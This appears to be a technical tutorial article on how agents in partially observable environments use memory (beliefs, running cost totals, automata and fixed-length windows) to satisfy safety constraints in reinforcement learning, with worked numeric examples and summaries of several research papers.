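# Memory for safe decision-making in partially observable environments

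## Why an agent that cannot see everything needs memory to stay safe

In the study of automated decision-making, an agent is a system, such as a robot, a factory controller or a program that drives a car, that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action. Its environment is partially observable when that information leaves out something the right action depends on. Most real environments are like this. A camera cannot show what is behind a wall, and a single picture of a street does not show how fast anyone in it is walking. An agent can often work out the missing part from what it saw and did earlier, but only if it keeps some record of the past. The tutorial *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) gives the example of a simulated running robot whose sensors measure only how fast each joint is turning. The robot can recover the joint angles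 by adding up those speeds over time, but not from the current reading alone.

Memory matters more when safety is at stake, because the agent often cannot see what would make a situation dangerous, such as whether a cable carries current or whether a child who ran behind a parked van is still there. An agent without memory treats two situations the same if they look alike when it has to choose, even if one is harmless and the other is not.

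The theory goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998) later brought the resulting model from operations research into artificial intelligence. The paper opens with the example of a robot that mistakes one corridor of an office building for another. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, and it still has to decide where to go.

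### States, observations, rewards and costs

Suppose a machine behind a closed door is either live or off, and crossing the room while it is live is dangerous. The agent cannot see the machine, but it has a sensor that shows "alarm" or "quiet" and is sometimes wrong. The hidden state is the true condition of the environment, here whether the machine is live or off. An observation is what the agent receives, here a sensor reading. The agent's actions are to take another reading, cross the room, or stay out. A reward is a number for progress at the task, such as 1 for getting across, and a cost is a number for an unsafe event, such as 1 for crossing while the machine is live.

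The Markov decision process is the standard model for an agent that can see the state of its environment. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the state and the action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember anything earlier. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, works the same way, except that the agent cannot see the state. Instead, it receives an observation whose probability depends on the new state and the action just taken. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) illustrated the model in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* with a machine whose internal condition the controller cannot see.

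The simplest way to act in a POMDP is a memoryless policy, a rule that chooses an action from the current observation alone. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot following such a rule in the office building does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Choosing at random among several actions helps a little, because the robot will sometimes do the right thing in each of two places it cannot tell apart, whereas a fixed rule can keep it going in a loop forever. Neither kind of rule lets the robot find out where it is.

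Safety enters through a second tally. A constrained POMDP is a POMDP in which the agent must also keep a separate cost within a limit. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, state the problem in its usual form:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

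Here *π* is the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions; *s* and *a* are the state and action at step *t*; *r* and *c* are the reward and the cost; and *d* is the cost limit. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, as if each run had a 1 − *γ* chance of ending at every step. 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes. The agent's goal is to earn as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average discounted cost at or below *d*.

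Folding the danger into the reward as a penalty makes the balance between performance and safety hard to set, an earlier argument that Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) take up in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*. Suppose the agent must cross now or never, with a reward of 1 for crossing and a penalty of 20 for crossing while the machine is live. Crossing is then worthwhile whenever the risk that the machine is live is below 5%. If the reward doubles, perhaps because the delivery has become more urgent, the same penalty lets the agent cross at any risk below 10%. A separate limit on danger stays the same when the reward changes, but solution methods then have to track both quantities. *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs* (Isom, Meyn and Braatz, 2008) does this by giving every candidate plan one value for the objective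 and another for the constraint.

### History and belief

The history is the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode, starting with the first observation, then the first action, then the second observation, and so on. It contains all the information the agent has to act on, but it is awkward to base decisions on because it grows with every step. With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are about two million possible histories after ten steps.

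A POMDP allows something more compact. The belief is the probability of each possible hidden state, given the history. It has one number per state, however long the episode lasts, and the agent can revise it step by step without going back to the old observations. If the belief is *b*, the agent takes action *a* and then observes *o*, the new belief in a state *s′* follows from Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\,\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{\tilde s}O(o\mid \tilde s,a)\,\sum_{s}T(\tilde s\mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

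*T* gives the probability that the action leads from one state to another, and *O* gives the probability of the observation in the resulting state. The sum in the numerator uses the old belief and *T* to compute the probability of reaching each state. *O* then weights each state by the probability of the observation there, and the denominator rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through the update in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that would hit a wall stays put. The agent starts on square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. After it moves east once without seeing the goal, the probabilities for those squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, because an agent that started on square 2 would most likely have reached the goal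 and seen it. After a second such move they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Although its observations have all been identical, the agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, because it remembers moving east twice without seeing the goal.

The belief is all the agent needs for choosing actions. The future depends on the past only through the present state, and once the agent has the correct belief, no other detail of its past adds information about that state. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The expected reward of an action is its reward in each state weighted by the belief, and the expected cost works the same way. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for any policy that uses the history, there is one that uses only the belief and the time step and produces the same probabilities for every pair of belief and action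 at every step. The proof concerns reward, but equal probabilities for those pairs also mean equal expected cost, so the argument carries over to the constraint in the formula above. It does not cover safety rules that depend on the running total of cost in the current episode, because two histories can lead to the same belief but leave different amounts of cost still allowed.

### The machine and the sensor, with numbers

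Suppose the machine is live with probability 0.3 and its condition does not change. The sensor shows "alarm" with probability 0.8 if the machine is live and 0.2 if it is off, and readings are independent given the machine's condition. The agent may cross only if the probability that the machine is live is at most 0.05.

Since the machine never changes, the belief needs no moving forward, and only the weighting by the observation remains. After one quiet reading the risk is

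$$\frac{0.3\times0.2}{0.3\times0.2+0.7\times0.8}=\frac{0.06}{0.62}\approx 9.7\%.$$

That is too high, so the agent takes another reading. If it is also quiet, the agent repeats the calculation starting from 9.7% instead of 30% and gets 2.6%, which is low enough to cross. If the first reading had been an alarm, the risk would have risen to 63%, and the quiet reading after it would have brought it back to exactly the original 30%.

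The odds that the machine is live start at 3 to 7. Each alarm multiplies them by four and each quiet reading divides them by four, so an alarm and a quiet reading cancel in either order. The agent can therefore remember just the number of quiet readings minus the number of alarms, instead of the full list of readings. The agent may cross once that number reaches 2.

Kaelbling and colleagues found the same kind of counter in their best-known example, in which one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a reward. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the reward door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent does best to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the other door. Opening a door immediately, with even odds, would lose 45 points on average. The machine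 example also supports their warning against acting on the most probable state. After one quiet reading, the machine has a 90% probability of being off, but the agent still may not cross.

A second agent remembers only its last reading and starts again from 30% each time. The table compares the two agents over the four possible pairs of readings.

| Readings, in order | How often this happens | Risk, from both readings | Risk, from the last reading only |
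|---|---|---|---|
| quiet, quiet | 46% | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| alarm, quiet | 16% | 30% | 9.7% |
| quiet, alarm | 16% | 30% | 63% |
| alarm, alarm | 22% | 87% | 63% |

Forgetting can make an agent too cautious. With the limit at 5%, the forgetful agent never crosses, however many quiet readings it takes, because the lowest risk it can compute is 9.7%. In almost half of all episodes, two readings together are enough to show that crossing is acceptable, but the agent still stays outside. It harms nobody but gets nothing done, and an operator watching this will be tempted to loosen the limit.

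Forgetting can also hide danger. After an alarm and then a quiet reading, the risk is 30%, but the forgetful agent computes 9.7%. With the limit at 5%, the mistake does no harm, because 9.7% is also above the limit and the agent does not cross. With the limit at 10%, the agent crosses after every quiet reading. In about a quarter of those crossings, the earlier reading was an alarm and the true risk is three times the limit. The fault is hard to notice because 9.7% is the correct average over all the occasions on which the last reading is quiet. That average combines a large group of episodes at 2.6% with a smaller group at 30%, so checking it would not reveal the error.

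In March 2018, an automated test vehicle fitted out by Uber killed a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to Fortune (2019), the car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then changed its classification of her several times and failed to predict that her path would cross the car's. Predicting a path takes several radar returns, linked as sightings of one moving object. Lost tracking history cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the system was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians, and perfect memory would not have fixed that.

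### A limit on each decision and a limit on the average

The 5% rule for the machine applies at the moment of crossing. The constrained POMDP's limit is weaker because it applies to the average cost calculated at the start, before any readings. Suppose the agent always takes exactly two readings, gets a reward of 1 for crossing, and incurs a cost of 1 for crossing while the machine is live, with a cost limit *d* of 0.05 and no discounting. Crossing only after two quiet readings has an average cost of 0.012. The optimal policy under this constraint also crosses in about 40% of the episodes with one alarm and one quiet reading, chosen at random, at a risk of 30% each time. These extra crossings raise the average cost to 0.05, which still satisfies the constraint.

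Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe this behaviour with a rover that must choose between two cave tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has rocks with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks costs 10 in wheel damage, so its expected cost is 5, which is exactly the limit. If the rover's sensor, which is right 80% of the time, indicates rocks, the expected cost rises to 8. The optimal policy still enters, because the expected cost was within the limit at the start. They call this "stochastic self-destruction" and trace it to the way the problem is posed, so a better solver would not remove it. They instead require the expected total cost, counted from the start, to stay within the limit at every later belief the rover can reach. Even an agent with perfect memory can satisfy its cost constraint at the start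 and exceed the limit later, so readers should check when the constraint applies.

### Why agents rarely compute the belief

To compute the exact belief, the agent needs a correct model of how often the sensor errs, how the state changes and how probable each state was initially. If any of these is wrong, the belief is wrong too. Suppose the door sensor were stuck on "quiet" whenever its first reading was quiet. The second reading would then add no information, and the risk would stay at 9.7% while the agent computed 2.6%.

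The other obstacle is the size of the belief. It has one number per state, and a floor of 100 squares, each either blocked or clear, has about 10³⁰ states. When the state is continuous, as with positions and speeds, the sums in the update become integrals. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* explains that these integrals usually have no workable solution. A well-known exception is the Kalman filter, which computes the belief exactly when the dynamics are linear and all the noise follows a bell curve.

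Choosing good actions based on the belief is harder still. The exact algorithm that Kaelbling and colleagues proposed became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Approximate methods have since handled problems with millions of states, but planning in a POMDP is still intractable in general, even with a known model. Zaccaria and colleagues note this, and add that an agent without a model may need exponentially many trials to learn a near-optimal policy.

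Engineers who have a model or a simulator often use an approximate belief. A particle filter keeps many guesses about the state and weights each by how well it explains the observations. For the machine, suppose 300 guesses are "live" and 700 are "off". After a quiet reading, weighting them by 0.2 and 0.8 gives totals of 60 and 560, so the probability of "live" is again 9.7%. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a record of the agent's explicit belief helps after an accident, because investigators can tell whether the agent was mistaken about the state or knew it well enough and chose badly.

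When no model is available, as is usual in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, a learned memory takes the belief's place. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* notes that explicit beliefs are uncommon there. The history contains the same information, so the agent can feed a stack of recent observations to its policy, or train a neural network to condense the history into a vector, a list of numbers that helps it choose, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes. Recurrent networks update a fixed-size memory with each new observation, while Transformers look back over stored steps. For safety, the vector has to retain information about danger as well as reward, so Hogewind and colleagues train theirs to predict cost along with the next observation and the reward. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating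 for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a compact summary of the history to estimate only the probability that a given action will soon lead to a violation. These methods often work well in practice, but a learned vector, unlike a belief, has no entry labelled "probability that the machine is live". If training has taught the network to drop an early alarm, nobody can see the omission by looking at the memory.

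## Working out what a constraint requires the agent to remember

What an agent must remember depends on the constraint. If it has to limit the risk of crossing while a machine is live, every sensor reading matters, including a past alarm, because each one changes its belief about whether the machine is live. If it has to finish a drive on one tank of fuel, it needs to know how much it has burned, even if it can see everything on the road. A hospital robot that must disinfect itself between the infectious ward and the kitchen needs to know whether it has been in the ward since it last disinfected itself, which it may not be able to tell from the corridor it is in.

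| What the constraint depends on | Example | What the agent has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state | Cross only if the machine is live with probability at most 5% | The belief, or a substitute for it |
| The cost already spent | Never use more fuel than the tank holds | The running total |
| Earlier events | After the ward, stay out of the kitchen until disinfected | The stage the rule has reached |

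The fuel limit and the hospital rule require memory even when nothing about the present state of the environment is hidden.

### Limits on the average cost

An ordinary POMDP has at least one optimal policy that never randomises, but a limit on the average cost can make randomising necessary. Suppose the agent always takes two readings and its average cost is limited to 0.05. If it crosses only after two quiet readings, its average cost is less than half the limit. If it also crosses after an alarm followed by a quiet reading, its average cost rises to 0.060, which exceeds the limit. No fixed rule has an average cost between these two, so the optimal policy has to choose at random when the readings are mixed. This raises the share of episodes in which the agent crosses from 46% to 59%.

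Banning randomisation would not stop the self-destructive behaviour of the rover in the cave, because the rover already follows a deterministic rule. In a simplified version of the example that Ho and colleagues analyse, continuing through tunnel A has an expected cost of 8 after a reading of "rocks" and 2 after the equally likely reading of "no rocks", so the average equals the limit of 5. Whether the rover may continue after reading "rocks" therefore depends on what it would have done after reading "no rocks", and no record of its own past contains that information.

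Re-planning as information arrives, the usual practice, also lowers the rover's reward. The original plan earns 12 on average. A rover that starts on this plan and re-plans after the reading, still under the limit of 5, switches to tunnel B if the reading is "rocks". It ends up with less than the 10 it would have earned by choosing B at the outset. In simulation, a standard solver that re-planned at every step earned 6.1.

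The recursive limit that Ho and colleagues propose removes this dependence on other branches. To apply it, the agent carries an allowance *d*, which starts at the cost limit and changes with each action:

$$d_{t+1}=\frac{d_t-C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

Here *C* is the expected cost of the action under the current belief, and dividing by the discount factor converts the allowance to the units of the next step. The expected cost of everything still to come may never exceed the current allowance. The agent has to remember only its belief and this allowance, which is a single number. If some policy can meet the limits, then there is an optimal policy that does not randomise, and the best plan from any later point is part of the best plan from the start. For the agent at the door, which crosses at most once, a recursive limit of 0.05 amounts to the 5% rule.

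Their algorithm, ARCS, kept the allowance from going negative in every trial on six benchmark problems. With a near-optimal solver for ordinary constrained POMDPs, it went negative in 36% to 75% of trials. The loss in reward varied a good deal, with ARCS earning 11.8 against 12.0 in one rock-collecting problem and 6.6 against 10.8 in a larger one. Some of that gap may come from the algorithm rather than the stricter limit. ARCS searches a tree of histories, cannot reuse results from one branch when the same belief turns up in another, and may never finish on some problems. With the limit set too high to matter, ARCS reached a reward of 15.3 on one problem after 1,000 seconds, while a standard solver reached 24.0.

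Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study limits of this type in environments where the agent sees the whole state. Although the limit after each history depends on the current state, a policy that uses only that state can do strictly worse than one that uses the history. Finding even an approximately optimal policy that uses only the state is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. The problem becomes easier when the policy may use the history, and their polynomial-time algorithm for this case comes within a chosen margin of the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most another chosen margin.

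### Limits that hold at every moment

Even a limit renewed after every history applies to expected cost, so individual runs can go over it. That is no help with fuel, since a car cannot run on expected petrol, as McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out. They study anytime constraints, which require the total cost so far to stay within a budget *B* at every step, with probability 1:

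$$\Pr\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le B\ \text{ for every step } k\Big]=1$$

Suppose a delivery robot that always knows where it is passes two optional shortcuts, one after the other. Each has a cost of 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise. The robot learns the cost as soon as it has taken the shortcut, and the total cost may never exceed 1. If the robot remembers the first cost, it can take the first shortcut every time and the second only when the first cost was 0, which makes 1.5 shortcuts on average. If it doesn't remember the first cost, its decision about the second shortcut can't depend on it. Taking both would then risk a total of 2, so the robot can take only one. Remembering that it took the first shortcut doesn't help, because it needs to know the cost.

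| Limit | What the robot does | Shortcuts on average | Runs with a total cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | Takes both | 2 | 25% |
| Recursive limit of 1 | Takes both | 2 | 25% |
| Total never above 1, cost remembered | Takes the second only if the first was free | 1.5 | None |
| Total never above 1, cost not remembered | Takes one | 1 | None |

The recursive limit makes no difference here because its formula deducts the first shortcut's expected cost, 0.5, whether the actual cost was 1 or 0. The remaining allowance of 0.5 exactly covers the second shortcut.

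The loss from forgetting can be much larger than half a shortcut. McMahan and Zhu prove this with a two-step environment that has a single, fully visible state. The first step has a cost of either *B* or zero, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent may take an option with reward *x* and cost *B*. An agent that remembers the first cost takes the option whenever that cost was zero, and gets an average reward of *x*/2. An agent that doesn't remember it must always decline and gets no reward, because any positive probability of taking the option creates a chance of incurring *B* twice, which would exceed the budget. Since *x* can be arbitrarily large, so can the loss from forgetting.

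Under a limit on the average cost, the same agent would need no memory, because a fully visible constrained problem always has an optimal policy that randomises using only the current state and time step. With an average limit of *B*, that policy takes the option half the time, and its total cost reaches 2*B* in a quarter of runs. Eliminating these violations by tightening the average limit requires lowering it to *B*/2, and then the agent again earns nothing.

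The agent can remember the sum of its past costs instead of the full list. McMahan and Zhu pair each state with the cost so far and remove every action that might push the total over the budget. The result is an ordinary, unconstrained Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve, and its optimal policy needs no randomisation.

The difficulty then depends on the number of possible totals. When costs are small whole numbers, as with the shortcuts, there are few. With arbitrary costs, the number can double at every step. The problem then includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag, so it is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. The exact method took about a minute on a 15-step problem. A version that rounds the running total down to a coarser scale handled 100 steps in about two seconds and guarantees that the agent never exceeds the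 budget by more than 10%. An operator who cannot accept any excess can run this version with a smaller budget. This gives up some reward, but the loss was small in tests of up to 50 steps. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that keeps to all of them is NP-hard.

Many researchers now add the budget to the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists several examples, including Sauté RL, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state the agent sees. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does this for agents with a budget for steps, tokens (the fragments in which language models process text) or calls to other software. After each turn, the system subtracts what the agent used from the remaining budget and writes the result into the text the agent reads next, so the agent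 does not have to keep its own tally.

Keeping a running total works only if each step's cost is observable. If the robot never finds out whether a shortcut damaged its wheels, the total is part of the hidden state, and the agent can have only a belief about it. An absolute limit then tends to forbid almost everything. The agent at the door could never cross under a budget of zero, because no number of quiet readings brings the risk down to exactly zero. Ho and colleagues constrain expected costs for this reason.

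### Rules about the order of events

The hospital robot's rule has the form "never enter B after A until C", where A is the infectious ward, B the kitchen and C the disinfection station. The robot could follow this rule by logging every room it visits, but it needs to remember much less. A finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states that moves between them as events occur, can track the rule with three states.

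| Current state | Enters ward (A) | Enters kitchen (B) | Disinfects (C) | Goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Contaminated | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Contaminated | Contaminated | Violated | Clear | Contaminated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A robot that goes from the ward to the disinfection station, the corridor and then the kitchen ends in "clear", while one that skips the disinfection station ends in "violated". Both robots see the same corridor before they enter the kitchen, and only the automaton's state differs. Until a violation occurs, the robot has to remember whether it has visited the ward since it was last disinfected, however long ago that visit was. A memory that holds only a fixed number of recent steps, like the shortened histories that Zaccaria and colleagues use, loses the visit if the robot spends long enough in the corridors.

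*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a safety method on such automata for regular safety properties, which are rules whose violations an automaton can always recognise after finitely many events. The method pairs the automaton's state with the environment's state, so the robot chooses its action for "corridor, contaminated" separately from "corridor, clear". Following the rule then means never reaching a pair marked "violated", and a policy that looks only at the current pair can be optimal. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) uses the automaton's state to decide which safety condition currently applies. For the hospital robot, "stay out of the kitchen" would apply only in the contaminated state. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, that method does not guarantee safety while the agent is learning.

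RECREG enforces the rule with a shield. Training produces a task policy, which collects reward, and a backup policy, which makes a violation as unlikely as possible. When the task policy proposes an action, the system estimates the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and follows the backup policy from then on. If the estimate is below that step's threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. If the thresholds of all steps add up to at most *ε*, and following the backup policy from the start would keep the risk below *ε*, the agent breaks the rule with probability at most *ε*. The proof holds for any task policy but requires correct risk estimates. The system can compute the risk from a known model, estimate the model from experience, or learn the risk directly.

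Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG, given a known model, with an earlier shielding method, ProbShield, in four small environments. RECREG earned more reward in all four. It met the safety target in three, and in the fourth its measured safety was 95.1% against a target of 96%, a gap within the margin of error. They also tested it on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers on a limited supply of oxygen. One rule, which includes surfacing only with a diver on board, needs an automaton with 5 states. Another rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. It needs 31 states because the automaton has to count the steps.

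In Seaquest, the agent did not receive the automaton's state. The automaton only marked violations during training, so a recurrent model of the game had to encode the history. Over five training runs for each rule, RECREG scored higher than the comparison methods and kept violations rare. The evidence is stronger for the second rule, because even an agent trained without the first rule seldom broke it, as that rule largely describes good play. The formal guarantee applies to such games only if the learned model is accurate enough.

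Automata can also shape what a Transformer learns from recorded episodes. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write rules in LTLf, a logic for statements about finite sequences such as "always avoid bombs" or "eventually reach the goal". A program turns each rule into an automaton. During training, the Transformer generates sample episodes, and a softened version of the automaton, which works with probabilities instead of definite events, computes how likely each one is to satisfy the rule. The training loss is

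$$L=\alpha L_{\varphi}+(1-\alpha)L_{\mathcal D}$$

where the first term penalises a low probability of satisfying the rule, the second penalises departures from the recorded data, and *α* sets the balance.

Ansarifard and colleagues tested this on one small grid world with bombs and goals, with three runs per setting. A Decision Transformer, which chooses actions to reach a requested total reward, hit a bomb in every episode without the extra term. At *α* = 0.8 it satisfied the rules in every episode and reached the goal. Values up to 0.4 changed nothing, and at 0.6 it avoided the bombs but never reached the goal. A Trajectory Transformer, which models whole sequences of states, actions and rewards, improved much less. It avoided bombs in 50% of episodes instead of 35%, and reached the goal safely in 4.7% instead of 1.8%. They call the Trajectory Transformer results preliminary and do not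 explain the difference. The rules they tested require little memory, since a bomb is visible from the agent's current position and reaching a goal ends the episode. The experiment therefore does not show whether a Transformer trained this way would remember an earlier visit to the ward.

### Rules that nobody has written down

Sometimes people can recognise an unsafe run without being able to state the rule it broke. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, learn such rules from trajectories (sequences of states and actions), each labelled only as safe or unsafe. At each step, a recurrent network updates a summary vector and outputs a score, which is the logarithm of a probability. The sum of the scores is the logarithm of the predicted probability that the whole trajectory is safe. One very low score is enough to make this probability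 low, so training on whole-trajectory labels pushes the network to attribute a violation to particular steps. A reinforcement learning algorithm, SafeSAC-H, then uses the scores as a safety signal and gives the summary vector to the policy as an additional input.

The hidden rules in the tests covered stretches of time. One simulated walker had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a threshold. Simulated balls and cars could spend at most three of the last 20 steps (15%) outside a safe zone. To know when a step outside stops counting, an agent has to remember when it happened, and there are more than a thousand possible combinations of such steps. For each task, a script labelled about 400,000 trajectories that an unconstrained agent had produced while learning. The safety network then classified trajectories with 97% to 99% accuracy.

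Across ten training runs, SafeSAC-H learned policies for the robot simulations that met the target of following the true rule in 90% of runs and still earned good rewards. A version whose policy and value estimates did not receive the summary vector did worse in three of the seven robot tasks, but reasonably well in almost all of them. Low and Kumar suggest that such a policy can learn which current states tend to follow an unsafe stretch. For example, a walker that is moving fast now has probably been moving fast for a while. This clue would not help the hospital robot, because the corridor looks the same either way.

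Low and Kumar (2025) apply the approach to hidden budgets in *TRACES*. Each step has a cost, a run is unsafe once the total passes a limit, and the learner knows neither the costs nor the limit. After every step, TraCeS estimates the probability that the run so far is safe, and scores the step by the ratio of the new estimate to the previous one. If the estimate goes from 0.98 to 0.97 and then to 0.30, the last two steps score 0.99 and 0.31, which attributes most of the drop to the last step. Because the ratios multiply to the estimate for the whole run, one label per run is enough for training. The policy again receives the summary vector, which can serve the same purpose as the running total in an anytime constraint.

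A simpler design, which estimates a cost for each step and a budget directly, did poorly on several tasks. Adding the same amount to the budget and the total cost leaves its predictions unchanged, so neither value can be determined from the labels. The simpler design had an average cost of 284 in a simulated hopping task where the true limit was 25. TraCeS kept the average cost over eight training runs below 25 on all 12 control tasks. Its reward was usually somewhat lower than that of a standard method that knew the costs and the limit: 17.4 against 18.3 in one driving task, and 2,373 against 3,008 for a running robot. In a walking task, TraCeS had an average cost of 24.1 with a standard deviation of 3.9 between training runs, so some runs probably exceeded the limit.

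The scores peak in the five steps after the total cost passes 25, although the 25 costly steps before that used up the budget. TraCeS can therefore locate the moment a run became unsafe more reliably than the decisions that led to it. It also assumes that costs are never negative, so an unsafe run can never become safe again. Anytime constraints allow negative costs, which McMahan and Zhu use to represent refuelling.

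Both methods got their labels from a script that knew the true rule, whereas people would make mistakes. TraCeS used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories per task in the eight tasks with published counts, in addition to earlier training on labelled data from an existing collection. *SafeMIL* (2025) needs fewer labels because it learns from a limited number of runs marked as bad and a large unlabelled collection of good and bad runs. But it uses the standard constrained model with a fully visible state and an average cost limit, so it does not address rules that require memory.

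## Deciding how long the memory must be

An agent can often follow a rule about spending or the order of events by remembering one number or one label. Limiting a danger it cannot see is harder, because computing its exact belief about the hidden state requires a model that most agents lack. The simplest substitute is a window, a record of the last few observations and actions. Zaccaria and colleagues work out how long the window must be for an agent learning from it to stay within a cost limit.

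### Turning the last few steps into a state

A window of length *l* holds the last *l* actions and the last *l* + 1 observations, or the whole history if fewer than *l* steps have passed. The method treats each possible window as if it were a fully visible state. Since there are finitely many windows, this turns the constrained POMDP into an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve.

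This window model needs an expected reward, an expected cost and a set of next-step probabilities for every window. Zaccaria and colleagues define them using a belief computed from the window alone, by starting from the initial probabilities, as if the episode had begun where the window begins, and applying Bayes' rule to the window's contents. Suppose the agent at the door keeps two readings and has seen an alarm followed by two quiet readings. The true risk that the machine is live is 9.7%, but the window model puts it at 2.6% because the window contains only the quiet readings. A learning agent never computes these beliefs, but it makes the same mistake because it treats identical windows as identical situations.

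### How quickly the past stops mattering

A short window is enough when old observations carry little information about the present. Suppose the machine no longer stays live or off but switches between the two with probability 5% at every step, and the agent reads the sensor only once. Right after the reading, the risk is 63% if the sensor showed "alarm" and 9.7% if it showed "quiet". The gap between these two risks then shrinks by a tenth at every step, from 53 percentage points to 19 after ten steps and 5 after 22. By then the agent loses little by forgetting the reading.

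Filter stability is the property that old observations matter less and less to the current belief. Zaccaria and colleagues assume a strong version of it:

$$\big\|b^{h,(a,o)}-b^{h',(a,o)}\big\|_{TV}\le(1-\kappa)\,\big\|b^{h}-b^{h'}\big\|_{TV}$$

Here *b* with the superscript *h* is the belief after history *h*, and (*a*, *o*) is one more action and observation. The bars denote total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to the same event. For the machine, this is the difference in risk. If two agents take the same action and receive the same observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink by at least the fraction *κ*, whatever their pasts. After *l* shared steps, their beliefs differ by at most (1 − *κ*)^*l*. The switching machine without readings has *κ* = 0.1.

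The condition is stricter than it looks, because a surprising observation can push two similar beliefs apart even in the switching machine, which forgets its past quickly. When the agent reads the machine's sensor at every step, its risk is 3.8% after two quiet readings and 2.3% after three. If the next reading is an alarm, these become 27% and 23%, and the gap grows from 1.6 to 3.7 points. Whatever the readings, the beliefs of two agents who share the last *l* steps differ by at most 0.9^*l*. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume only this weaker form of the condition in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* and obtain the same error bound for reward. Zaccaria and colleagues' proof also uses only the weaker form, so their bound applies to the switching machine with *κ* = 0.1.

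Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, proved the first explicit rate at which window policies approach the best possible policy, for a known model. They also use a test for filter stability that needs only the model's probabilities. It measures how much the next-state probabilities from two different states overlap, and how much the observation probabilities overlap, and takes the worst case of each. The past fades exponentially on average if

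$$(1-\text{state overlap})\times(2-\text{observation overlap})<1.$$

For the switching machine, the state overlap is 0.1 and the sensor overlap is 0.4, which gives 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44, so the machine fails the test even though the influence of its past does fade. To pass, it would have to switch with a probability of about 19% per step, or more than 25% with a perfect sensor. Kara and Yüksel stress that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing the test doesn't show that the influence of the past persists. In *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025) give the test with a 1 in place of Kara and Yüksel's 2. Even a machine that never changes would pass that version, although its old readings never lose their weight.

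### How large the error can be

Zaccaria and colleagues turn the fading of the past into a bound on total reward and total cost, where each step's reward and cost lie between 0 and 1. If the window belief is off by at most (1 − *κ*)^*l*, the expected cost of the next action is off by at most twice that. The probabilities of the next observation are also off by at most twice that in total. A wrong prediction of the next observation can distort everything that follows, which is worth at most 1/(1 − *γ*). Each step therefore contributes an error of at most 2(1 − *κ*)^*l*/(1 − *γ*), and summing over discounted steps brings in the same factor again:

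$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^{l}}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}$$

Any policy that acts on the window has a true reward and cost that are each within *δ*(*l*) of their values in the window model. Conversely, for any policy that uses the whole history, some window policy has a reward and cost in the model that are each within *δ*(*l*) of the original policy's true values. The proof builds this window policy by copying how often the original takes each action when a given window occurs.

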